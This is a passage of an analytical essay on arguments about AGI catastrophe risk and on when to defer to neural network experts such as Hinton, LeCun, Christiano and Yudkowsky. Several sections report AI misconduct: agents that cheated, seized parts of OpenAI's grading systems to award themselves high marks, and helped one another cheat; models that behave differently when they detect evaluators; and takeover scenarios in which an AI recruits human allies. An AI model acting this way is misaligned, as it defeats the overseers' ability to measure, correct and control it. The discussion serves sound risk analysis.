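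The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that building superintelligence with a poor understanding of it would lead to catastrophe, but the argument also depends on other premises. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that superintelligence built with "our current methods and our current understanding" would go catastrophically wrong. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, summarizes the argument that people will get only one chance to specify a superintelligence's values, because a failure on the first try would be catastrophic. The post compares doing this with so little understanding to coaching a high-school student to secure a computer against the National Security Agency on his first attempt.

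The "one chance" premise matters most here. People can tolerate not knowing how something works if they can study its failures and try again, as engineers did with steam boilers. A related argument holds that training will fail in the same way natural selection failed to make humans care about what it selected for. Christiano disagrees. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy because developers can shape training deliberately, and that careful breeding for friendliness would probably keep working well past human ability. Breeders needed no theory of genes, but they did need to see the trait they were selecting. If dogs could tell when a judge was present, breeders would end up selecting for good behavior in front of judges.

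### "This architecture cannot reach general intelligence"

Former Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, made the best-known argument about architecture. He makes the first three of these claims, and many readers add the fourth.

1. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, one token at a time.
2. General intelligence needs things this cannot supply, including a model of how the physical world responds to actions, lasting memory and the ability to plan.
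3. So larger language models will not become AGI.
4. So the danger from AI is small or remote.

One of LeCun's reasons is his 2024 estimate that a four-year-old has seen about 50 times as much data as a large language model, nearly all of it about the physical world. He put the model's training data at about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, which comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes.

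Another reason is that errors can accumulate. If each new token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. In a 2022 paper, LeCun proposed an alternative system that learns to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every detail, and chooses its actions by comparing the predicted results.

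Results from 2026 count heavily against the argument about errors. *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Christiano, in his second Hinton Lecture in Toronto on 10 November, cited a Center for AI Safety test built from freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems now do around 40% of them acceptably, up from under 2% a year earlier. If such a job takes 50,000 tokens, an invented figure, LeCun's formula gives a 40% success rate only when e is about one in 55,000. More plausibly, models make mistakes far more often than that and then correct them, which the formula assumes they cannot do.

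The argument about data also looks weaker, at least for intellectual work. People born blind reason as well as anyone despite receiving almost none of LeCun's 10¹⁵ bytes, though they do have touch and movement. Mathematics doesn't require sight, and Christiano said that AI made more progress in it in October than in the whole previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he then asked what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. He conceded that it is messier than mathematics and more limited by shortages of computing power.

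LeCun's point about memory has held up better. Hassabis, who expects AGI soon, also complains that current systems cannot learn continuously. The systems that did well in 2026 had a great deal of reinforcement learning on top of text prediction, so LeCun can fairly say that prediction alone was not enough. That defends a narrow form of the third claim, but that form has little bearing on what companies build.

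The step to the fourth claim would fail even if LeCun were right about the third. *For the Record* (2023), a forum post from a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, predicts unusually clearly that deep learning will never produce superintelligence. It defines superintelligence by feats so extreme, such as enclosing a star to collect its energy, that nobody could dispute them. Nothing since has refuted the prediction, but readers saw at once that it implied little about safety. One asked whether a deep learning system could cause a catastrophe before anyone reached superintelligence, and another asked whether such a system could design a successor of a different kind. At his new company, AMI Labs, LeCun is trying to build machines without the limits he describes. If he succeeds, those limits will no longer be a reason for reassurance.

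LeCun's calm also rests on a claim about engineering practice, which could be true of any architecture. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the recent incidents were "totally preventable" and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments for testing agents, were "leaky and horribly designed".

### "Training rewards high scores, so models learn to cheat"

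Christiano gave the fullest recent version of this argument in his three Hinton Lectures on 9–11 November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.

1. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score.
2. Scores measure what developers want imperfectly, so cheating sometimes scores higher than honest work.
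3. So models learn to seek high scores, including by cheating.
4. When developers penalise the cheating they catch, models sometimes learn to hide it better.
5. So a capable enough model might take control away from people in order to protect its score.

The first three steps have a long history. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent learning a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It crashed, caught fire and didn't finish the race, but it outscored human players by about 20%. Goodfire's models that learned to peek at the answers are a modern equivalent.

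Christiano relies on the July incident for the fourth step. In his account, summarised in El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), the agents first found that cheating was the quickest way to complete their tasks, and then that they would lose points if the evaluators noticed. They set out to learn how OpenAI was grading them, and within a week they controlled parts of its internal systems and were giving themselves high marks. Christiano asks what the same kind of failure would look like with the AI systems of 2028, which might treat human interference as the main obstacle to a high score.

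LeCun had answered this reading of the incident six weeks before the lectures, telling Forlini, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." The agents broke their operators' instructions, so in the ordinary sense they did not do what OpenAI asked, but they did pursue what training had rewarded. If "asked" means "rewarded in training", LeCun's remark fairly states Christiano's premise, and the two men mostly disagree about the remedy. LeCun would build better sandboxes, while Christiano doubts that sandboxes will hold against much more capable systems.

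Another weak point in the argument is the word "seek" in the third step. Training strengthens the computations that led to a high score, but the resulting model might value the score itself, finishing tasks, or pleasing the grader, or it might just have habits that worked. In *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) makes the strong version of the argument, that an agent that maximises long-term reward has an incentive to take complete control of its reward if it can confidently do so, and that complete control means blocking people. The logic is sound for such an agent, but it is an open question whether today's training produces one. Cohen knows of ways to avoid the problem, such as training agents to imitate people or to care only about immediate reward, but he thinks they all seem to make a system less capable, so companies would need an international agreement to adopt them.

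Developers can also train models to cheat less. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% of the time, while several other companies' models had double-digit rates, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. These results are good evidence that cheating doesn't inevitably get worse as models improve, but weaker evidence that the models are honest. If the chances to cheat are independent, an agent that meets 100 of them in its work would still cheat at least once 55% of the time at the lower rate and 98% of the time at the higher one. Under step four, a model that has learned when to behave would also have low rates. Christiano said in the third lecture that systems already adjust their behaviour to what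 they believe an evaluator is looking for, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

The dispute is therefore about generalisation, meaning how behaviour that training instils in some situations carries over to others. The economists Gao and Wolitzky (2026) model this in *Training for Alignment*. In their model, a principal, such as an employer or an AI developer, can train an agent in only some situations. The agent then shifts its leanings to reduce the conflict between its old preferences and its new ones, and acts on those leanings in all other situations.

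In a simplified version of the model, an agent leans 4 points towards cutting corners, the right amount is 0, the developer can train half of all situations, and the agent gives equal weight to its old and new preferences. If the developer trains it to behave at exactly 0, its leaning in the untrained half settles at 2. Training it to −4 would bring the untrained half to 0 but make the agent far too careful in the trained half. If harm grows with the square of the error, the best choice is to over-correct slightly, to −0.8, which leaves a leaning of 1.6 in the untrained half. So training helps in situations it never covered, but some of the original fault remains there. Gao and Wolitzky also find that a more malleable agent is better for the developer only when the developer knows which leanings are possible and full alignment is one of them. Otherwise, malleability can do harm.

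Real networks may not follow that model, and until recently hardly anyone could measure the process. On 3 December, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a method for working out which training pressures make a trait such as cheating more common. Christiano's argument is qualitative, and the paper's team, which includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, says such arguments currently dominate this discussion.

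Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, disputes the last step. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025), he argues that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". A model that sometimes fudges a spreadsheet is a nuisance, but the catastrophe requires it to cheat when it has a real chance of taking power. That lowers the standard developers have to meet, but nobody can safely test a model on the inputs that matter most.

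### Extending today's problems or reasoning from the limit

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, described two ways of thinking behind such arguments in his 2022 essay series *More Is Different for AI*. Researchers who take the engineering approach start from current systems and look for problems that are already serious, or are minor but likely to grow. Those who take the philosophy approach consider the limit of very advanced systems, and accept thought experiments, such as the paperclip maximiser, that would be absurd as descriptions of existing systems. Both groups expect AI systems to pursue the wrong objectives, the engineers because of cases like recommendation algorithms that learned to promote outrage, and the philosophers because of general arguments about goals.

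*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, argues that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely be goal-directed, and that it would very likely have the wrong goals. Little in this argument depends on transformers or any other design, so it has outlasted several generations of technology. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz observes that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close to one he might have outlined in 2016.

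The engineering approach tends to miss problems that appear only past some threshold. Steinhardt's title refers to the physicist Philip Anderson's point that a large amount of something can behave in a fundamentally different way from a small amount, as uranium does when enough of it is packed together. The addition network that suddenly generalised is a small example from AI. The chatbots of 2020 could not recognise a test, so nobody studying them would have seen a model behave differently because it recognised one. People who reasoned about the limit of very capable systems had predicted this behaviour years earlier.

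Philosophers tend to miss what they could have learned from experiments. Many early thought experiments featured a machine that was brilliant at planning but very bad at understanding what people meant, whereas language models learned to interpret ordinary requests long before they could carry out long plans. Reasoning without experiments also makes it hard for evidence to change anyone's mind. A commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* (2026) complains that a leading pessimist seems sure the technical details do not matter, for reasons he has never made accessible.

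A 2023 debate shows the two habits in conflict. Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, argued that alignment was "basically solved" because training on human feedback had succeeded. His host, Liron Shapira, replied that an observer a million years ago could have studied fish that swim and beavers that build dams and concluded that no species would ever go to the moon. Pope's observations came from systems much weaker than the ones in dispute. Shapira's analogy addressed the jump to much stronger systems, but it gave no indication of when or whether training would stop working.

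Steinhardt, who came from the engineering side, thinks most machine learning researchers underrate thought experiments and most philosophers underrate data. In his lectures, Christiano tries to combine thought experiments and data by starting from an incident and its logs and extrapolating towards the limit. His account is strongest where he has logs to support it, and his extrapolation to 2028 depends on judgement.

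### Technical facts that changed someone's estimate

Hinton is the clearest case. For decades he studied how the brain might learn, and he assumed that making networks more like brains would make them better. Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to correct the weights. Nobody has found a way for the brain to do this exactly. In early 2023 Hinton concluded that backpropagation might be the better method. He reasoned that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, even though the largest language models then had at most about a trillion connections and a human brain has about 100 trillion. On those figures, a network stores well over 10,000 times more knowledge per connection than a brain does. Identical copies of a network can also pool what they learn by sharing changes to their weights, whereas people have to explain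 things to each other.

Hinton had expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more. He shortened that to between 5 and 20 years, left Google and began warning the public. His inference from how much a network can hold is reasonable as far as it goes, though GPT-4 had read vastly more than any person, and a brain also has to see and walk. LeCun uses the same contrast in his calculation, but he focuses on what text leaves out. A network packs an enormous amount of text into few connections, while a child learns about the physical world from experience that no text contains.

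Hinton's discovery was about ability, so to estimate the probability of extinction he also needs a view on whether people could control something smarter than themselves. This may be why his estimates vary so much. Bensinger and colleagues quote him in 2024 putting the existential threat at more than 50%, while in December of that year he gave 10–20% within thirty years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026).

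Christiano has moved further. *Why AI risk might be solved*, an older newsletter, lists him among four researchers who thought safety would probably be solved by default, partly because the field would fix problems as evidence of them appeared. In 2023 he told Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that there was a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. In September 2026 he estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. By mid-November he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the one-year risk of takeover was more like 10% than 1%.

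The evidence about speed changed most in those two months. Christiano had put the chance that AI research will keep accelerating at a half. He raised it to about two-thirds, and called the data low-confidence. He had seen the mathematics results, and three METR researchers who spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion, though they could not publish the data. Mowshowitz says in *AI #194* that many people made large changes to their timelines after METR's report. He thinks the changes were too large, partly because people were catching up on evidence they had ignored.

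Facts can also lower an estimate of risk. Shapira says Pope's knowledge of machine learning forced him to update his position in their debate, though not to abandon his fears. Other facts look relevant but don't change the estimate. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried, because he expected the hard part to begin once models could do work that people cannot check.

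### Which knowledge bears on which part of the risk

A takeover requires several things to go wrong in turn, and different specialists know about each.

| What has to happen | Technical knowledge that bears on it | What that knowledge leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AI capable enough to take control | Scaling results, limits of architectures, how efficiently networks learn | Whether companies or governments choose to stop |
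| It pursues something its makers did not intend | How training shapes goals and how far they generalise | What untested situations will bring out |
| Nobody notices in time | Interpretability, and whether models recognise tests | Whether anyone acts on a warning |
| It escapes its makers' control | Computer security | Whether rivals use the same safeguards |
| People cannot recover | Very little about networks | Nearly everything |

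Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and about a 10% chance of takeover in that year. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his figures imply a combined probability of about 30% for the remaining rows. Someone who accepts that 30% but agrees with LeCun about architecture, and so gives superintelligence a one-in-thirty chance, should put the year's risk at 1%. Someone who accepts Christiano's timing but thinks better training and sandboxes would halve the remaining risk should put it at 5%, and neither person should change their estimate on learning that a network multiplies matrices.

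Knowing how networks work helps least with the last row. Christiano described his 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, as "completely non-technical". The economist Robin Hanson made the main objection to that part of Christiano's case in *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk*, on Overcoming Bias. Hanson argues that if AI improves without one system leaping ahead, governments and courts will have similar AI on their side, and evading the law should be no easier for a misbehaving system than it is for organisations today. Christiano's second lecture contains a partial reply, that an AI could recruit human allies, play people with conflicting aims against each other, and leave the public unsure whether the AI or the government was to blame.

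Most of that argument is about politics. But Hanson's reply depends on the AI systems that enforce the law staying loyal when other AI systems break it, and researchers could test whether they do. In July, agents working on the same test helped one another cheat.

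## When to defer to neural network experts

Hardly anyone outside the field can run such tests or check the logs behind Christiano's figures, so most people's estimate of the risk depends on trusting someone else. Deference means moving one's belief towards another person's because of who they are, not because of their argument. People often defer to surgeons and structural engineers, and usually benefit from it.

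The argument for deferring to the people who build neural networks is that they know more about these systems than anyone else and that this knowledge bears on the risk from AGI, so outsiders should be about as worried as the builders are.

Deferring to neural network experts on AGI risk is difficult because they are not equally worried about it. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, while LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, says he has "zero concerns" about human extinction. Their disagreement shows that expertise in neural networks isn't enough to settle the question.

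### What the three pioneers know

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 forum post, opens with a friend who had found the arguments about AI risk unconvincing but changed his mind after hearing Hinton that May. The post discusses whether he was right to do so.

Each of the three had spent 30 to 40 years in the field. The post counts this in their favour, but no more than it would for any other deep learning expert. It ranks their knowledge of the details of current models below that of the people who build them. According to the post, the three had produced only one major paper in the previous five years, on a method for training image networks that came out of Hinton's group.

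The three get more credit for having been right early. When they started, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, programs that follow explicit rules written by people. The three worked on neural networks instead, and continued through a barren period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. By the same standard, the post gives less weight to Judea Pearl and Melanie Mitchell, two well-known researchers whose own approaches never came close to deep learning. Pearl is worried about AI and Mitchell is not, so this doesn't favour either side.

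The post then gives the pioneers less credit, because their bet succeeded for reasons other than their own. Hinton has said that he thought in biological terms because his father was a biologist. The post argues that networks probably work because they can form very rich, high-dimensional representations, and that their resemblance to brains matters little. A reader objected that the pioneers copied the brain because it is so capable, and that its abilities may well depend on the same kind of representation.

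The reader's argument is stronger. The brain was the only known example of general intelligence, and a guess can be broadly right even if its details are wrong. A more serious doubt is that many research programmes were competing in the 1980s, and the founders of whichever one won would have looked farsighted.

The post gives the pioneers very little credit as forecasters, noting that they, like nearly everyone, failed to foresee how fast AI would advance in the years before 2023. "There are no real experts in this domain", it says, at least none comparable to the physicists who predicted what an atomic bomb would do. It concludes that the three pioneers deserve more weight than most other sources, but that any single expert deserves less weight on this question than on most others. It also concludes that the friend had shifted their view too far.

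That is about right, but the post conflates two forecasts. The pioneers' known errors were about when capable systems would arrive. Whether people could control such systems is a separate question, and nobody has a track record of forecasting it.

### How far knowledge of networks carries

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, another forum post, argues that you should trust your doctor over an eight-year-old to read an MRI scan, but that perhaps you should weigh their views equally on a coming apocalypse. This goes too far for a plague, since the doctor knows how infections spread. An expert's knowledge can help predict one step in a chain of events without helping with the others, and neural network experts are in that position on AGI.

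A survey offers a rough check on how much understanding neural networks helps people forecast AI's future. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month, which includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. If understanding networks helped, the computer scientists' forecasts should differ from the economists'. The institute compared the groups in pairs on every question about AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20.

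The four groups may agree because knowing how networks work adds little to a forecast of their effects. Alternatively, the economists may have read what the computer scientists wrote and adopted it. In that case the expertise does help, but the groups' agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks, because three of them are partly repeating the fourth.

Past forecasting accuracy doesn't show whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) predicted events over short and long periods. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. But participants' accuracy on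 the short-run questions had almost no correlation with how much long-run risk they saw.

Headlines about what "AI experts" think may also rest on the views of people who have never trained a neural network. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament and was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he knew about as much about AI risk as the specialists he met. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes him as saying that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He met only a small fraction of the participants, so he may have missed some.

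Informed people can forecast AI progress quite well over a year or so. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey in which respondents predicted the best results AI would achieve on several tests by the end of the year. For a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The largest error was on a test of hacking skill, where respondents expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. It is sensible to defer to such people about next year's models, but forecasts of whether humanity will lose control of AGI can't be scored in a comparable way.

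### Experts without a theory

The forum essay *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning*, from the time of GPT-3, argues that outsiders overrate experts' forecasts of AGI. Many people believe AGI is coming this century mainly because specialists say so. But the essay points out that the specialists have no theory of why deep learning works, so their forecasts probably come from watching rapid progress, which anyone can do. Their views may therefore be closer to a lay person's than their credentials suggest.

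This overlooks the private information that builders have. An engineer at a leading company in 2021 had no theory, but she had access to unreleased models and records of how performance grew with computing power. METR's researchers changed their view of how fast AI research was accelerating in 2026 after looking at Anthropic's private data. Such access is a good reason to defer to people whether or not they have a theory, but only until the company releases the model and everyone can try it.

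A reader of the essay raised a neater objection, based on a rule of probability. Before you learn whether a group of experts has a theory, your trust in them must equal the average of what it would be after each answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. Suppose you trust a group's forecasts 50% and think there is an even chance that they have a theory. If learning that they have none would lower your trust to 40%, then learning that they have one must raise it to 60%. So anyone who trusts deep learning experts less for lacking a theory must give more trust to experts who understand their systems thoroughly.

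Understanding how an AI system works doesn't guarantee good forecasts. The programmers of symbolic AI wrote every rule and could explain every output, but their forecasts were terrible. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

The objection shows that understanding your own programs doesn't make you good at forecasting. One could reply in the essay's defense that Simon had a theory of his programs but not of intelligence, so he couldn't tell how much was still missing. Physicists could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed before anyone had built one, because their theory let them calculate the critical mass. No school of AI has had a comparable theory of intelligence. The essay's point therefore holds for long-range forecasts of AGI, whether they come from symbolic AI or deep learning.

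Another reader pointed out that if nobody understands deep learning well enough to say that it will reach AGI, then nobody, including the essayist, understands it well enough to say that it won't. The essayist put the chance of AGI within 50 years at under half because current methods seemed to lack something essential, but admitted in the discussion that this was a "very weak justification". The essayist also could not say whether progress so far came to 5, 0.5 or 0.05 on a scale from 0 in the 1950s to 100 at AGI. That much uncertainty gives no grounds for predicting a late date either. The reader concluded that most people should be less confident in every timeline, including their own.

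People who distrust experts often skip this step. They notice that the specialists are guessing, then return to their earlier beliefs without holding them to the same test.

### What well-informed people used to say

Around 2016, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many of the arguments about AGI risk first appeared, dismissed the idea that careless users of deep learning might stumble into something dangerous. The commenter said nobody sincerely believed that AGI built from deep neural networks was "right around the corner", except one ill-informed person on Reddit who the commenter hoped was joking. The commenter knew some machine learning, and recommended a graduate course in it to someone else in the same thread. In 2025, another user replied that the remark was now deeply ironic.

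The comment was about what people believed, and on that it was nearly right. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had been forecasting human-level AI for about 2028, but twelve years away may not count as around the corner. The comment's dismissive tone now looks wrong. The commenter assumed the belief was silly because few knowledgeable people held it, but few held it mostly because they had not yet seen what larger networks could do.

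Progress in mathematics also surprised specialists in 2026. In LEAP's first surveys, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In September, OpenAI had released a result on another of the problems.

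An early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast, and the more confident experts had said 81% or higher. But people who knew the mathematics best were astonished. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that he had never expected to see even a weaker version of the hypothesis proved in his lifetime. OpenAI's model had proved that version on 6 October. A good forecast needed both Keating's knowledge of how hard the problem was and the engineers' knowledge of how fast their models were improving. Forecasting AGI risk likewise requires knowledge of politics and computer security as well as networks.

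### Does Yudkowsky need to understand deep learning?

If neural network experts' views deserve extra weight, the views of people without that expertise presumably deserve less. Yudkowsky is the obvious test case because he did more than almost anyone to establish AGI risk as a subject but has no background in building neural networks.

Collier made the charge that started the latest round of this debate in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. She writes that in 2008 Yudkowsky was describing systems that programmers would code by hand, and that for years he was sceptical of neural networks, which he has since admitted was a mistake. The book is about neural networks but reaches the same conclusions. It argues that AI will have alien values because developers grow it instead of designing it, but Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006 that AI would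 have alien values, when he assumed that people would design it. Collier adds that current models learn from human writing, which might make their motives less alien. She also says that she worries about superintelligent AI herself.

The argument moved to the EA Forum that winter, in the comments under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an appeal for $6 million. A critic called Yarrow wrote that Yudkowsky had no training or experience in deep learning, and that some deep learning experts thought he got basic points wrong. Yarrow thought this mattered a great deal because Yudkowsky is close to certain that AGI would kill everyone. Yarrow called the questions of whether deep learning resembles human thinking, and whether any difference makes it deadly, "the whole ballgame", and argued that nobody would accept from first principles alone that every imaginable kind of AGI must be lethal.

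Yarrow also claimed that Yudkowsky still expected symbolic AI to win as late as 2015 or 2016. Another user pointed to a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky had already ruled out the old symbolic approach as a route to general intelligence, no matter how large the computer. Yarrow stood by the claim at first, but after finding the old Facebook exchanges, added a note in January 2026 asking readers to treat the recollection as unreliable. Nobody disputes the remaining charge, that Yudkowsky underrated neural networks for years.

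Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI but was speaking for himself, answered that architecture had never been central to the case. As he understands Yudkowsky, any system capable enough to end wars or cure ageing would be very hard to give exactly the right goals, whether programmers wrote it or training produced it. Opaque networks make this harder, but even a machine whose every part people understood would be hard to align. Sabien compared Yudkowsky's guesses about methods to guesses about the middle of a chess game against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, where people can't predict the moves but can predict that Stockfish will win.

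People know that Stockfish will beat them because they have seen it win repeatedly, in a game whose rules make it their opponent. AGI has no such record, and whether it would be an opponent at all is the question in dispute. The Stockfish analogy shows that people can sometimes be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will happen, but it gives no reason to think that AGI is one of those cases.

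A third commenter thought Sabien was defending an easier claim than MIRI's. The commenter found it reasonable to say that superintelligence would be hard to make safe, but MIRI says it would almost certainly kill everyone. To support that, the commenter wrote, MIRI would need to get into the details of how real AI works and rule out, for example, an AI that strikes a deal with people, or one that has no aims of its own and works as a tool. Sabien denied that he had switched claims, and pointed out that MIRI had long predicted faults that today's models do show, such as deception and hacking.

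The commenter is right about the probability, and Sabien is right that the basic worry doesn't depend on any one design. A general argument about capable systems with the wrong goals can justify taking the danger seriously. Near-certainty also requires knowing what goals training tends to produce and whether failures will show up early enough to fix, which are questions about deep learning. Yudkowsky's technical knowledge therefore matters much more to how much weight his probability estimate deserves than to whether people should read him.

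Yudkowsky's forecasting record supports the same conclusion. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, notes that in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would probably build an AI surpassing humans around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement building an AI that rewrote its own code, and thought it at least plausible that economic output would then grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Progress since then has been driven by huge amounts of data and computing power, which fits Hanson's side better.

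Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked bad examples and that a full survey would look better. He concludes that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but defer to his estimate no more than to that of any other clever person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He later said that he should have either dropped this claim about deference or defended it more explicitly. Ng's guess of centuries and Hinton's old timelines would fare no better under the same examination.

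Sabien also argued that anyone who defers to experts should look at the balance of expert opinion, which is split on AI risk. He said the split should itself worry people, because nuclear physicists don't disagree wildly about what will happen inside a reactor. Yarrow replied that this changes the subject, since Hinton can share Yudkowsky's fears without vouching for Yudkowsky's understanding of deep learning. Another reader said that the balance of expert opinion would not have helped much in 2005–2015, when most experts ignored the issue.

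Wide disagreement suggests that nobody understands the matter well. That should worry someone who had assumed there was no risk. It should also make someone who is 99% sure of extinction less sure, because poor understanding doesn't justify near certainty in either direction.

### What experts gain by being worried or calm

A statement is strong evidence only if the speaker would probably have said something else had the facts been different. Incentives matter because they can make someone say the same thing either way.

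AI companies have a motive to exaggerate, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's remark that some of the grandest claims about AI may have "at least one eye on marketing". That is a reason to check their claims, but company leaders' recent forecasts were more accurate than those of experts and the public. Todd's scoring found that the leaders had overestimated progress only slightly, while the other two groups had underestimated it. The leaders did forecast much faster progress than the LEAP panel, but the panel's industry members, about a quarter of whom worked at five leading companies, made much the same forecasts as the economists.

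It is harder to judge how incentives affect predictions of danger. A chief executive who warns of catastrophe makes the product sound powerful and the company sound responsible, but also invites regulation. LeCun has a commercial reason to call language models limited, because he has built his new company on the idea that they are a dead end. MIRI was asking for money when Sabien defended it. Yarrow, who risked only some downvotes, told Sabien that he would probably lose his job if he agreed with the criticism.

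Hinton's warning is the easiest to accept as sincere, because he left Google to give it and it contradicted his earlier view that AI needed to become more like the brain. He could still be wrong, but his reasons were probably the ones he gave, not marketing.

Forecasters often have no reward for being right, a problem that is harder to notice than a reward for being wrong. One of the essay's readers knew of no field in which specialists without a reward for accuracy did noticeably better than trained amateurs with good forecasting records. AI researchers earn promotion through papers and products, and being twenty years off about AGI does little harm to their careers.

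### Two worried experts and a dissenter

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AGI would be catastrophic, and then learn that an expert is worried. How much you should change that estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the expert would be to worry if AGI is that dangerous than if it isn't. If 60% of such experts would worry in the dangerous case and 20% in the safe case, the ratio is 3.

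The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and each piece of evidence multiplies the first number by its likelihood ratio. If one expert's worry has a ratio of 3, it makes the odds 3 to 9, or 25%. A second expert who reached the same view independently makes them 9 to 9, or 50%. If a third expert thinks the fears are overblown, and that opinion has a ratio of 1/3, the odds return to 3 to 9.

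Now suppose the second expert mostly repeats the first, perhaps because they read the same papers and talk every week. The second opinion then adds little, and the ratio might be only 1.2. All these ratios are invented for illustration.

| What you have heard | Second expert independent | Second expert largely repeats the first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% |
| One worried expert | 25% | 25% |
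| A second worried expert | 50% | 29% |
| A dissenter | 25% | 12% |

Your estimate ends at 2.5 times its starting value if the second expert is independent, but only 1.2 times if the second expert repeats the first, because the first expert and the dissenter cancel out.

The three pioneers fit this pattern of two worried experts and one dissenter, and it is hard to judge how independent their views are. Hinton and Bengio built the same field and were watching the same chatbots when they raised the alarm in 2023, so Bengio's worry is not entirely separate evidence. But LeCun worked in Hinton's group and later alongside Bengio, and he disagrees, so their shared background doesn't determine the conclusion. If Bengio's ratio is 2, the final estimate is 18%.

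How you came across the experts also matters. Among 100 experts, 60 would be worried in the dangerous case and 20 in the safe one, so a journalist looking for two worried experts to quote will find them either way. Their quotations therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1, however eminent the experts are. But if you ask three experts at random and two are worried, that is evidence of danger.

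Readers who have also followed the arguments can easily double count evidence. If Hinton's point about how much networks can learn has already raised your estimate, raising it again because he is worried counts much of the same evidence twice. The starting 10% may have the same problem if you got it from years of headlines about what experts think.

Deferring to the same experts won't make everyone agree. If two independent experts are worried and one dissents, someone who starts with a 1% estimate of the risk ends at about 3%, while someone who starts at 50% ends at 75%. Both give the experts the same weight, so most of the gap comes from their different starting beliefs.

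## What surveys of experts show

Surveys come closer to a random sample of experts than the quotations in news stories do, so they can help test the common claim that people who know more about neural networks worry less about AGI. That claim implies that most of the alarm comes from outsiders. Some safety researchers suspect instead that the experts who aren't worried have never studied the arguments for AGI risk. Both could be right, because knowing how to build neural networks is different from knowing about their risks.

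### Forecasters and machine learning authors, 2022–2023

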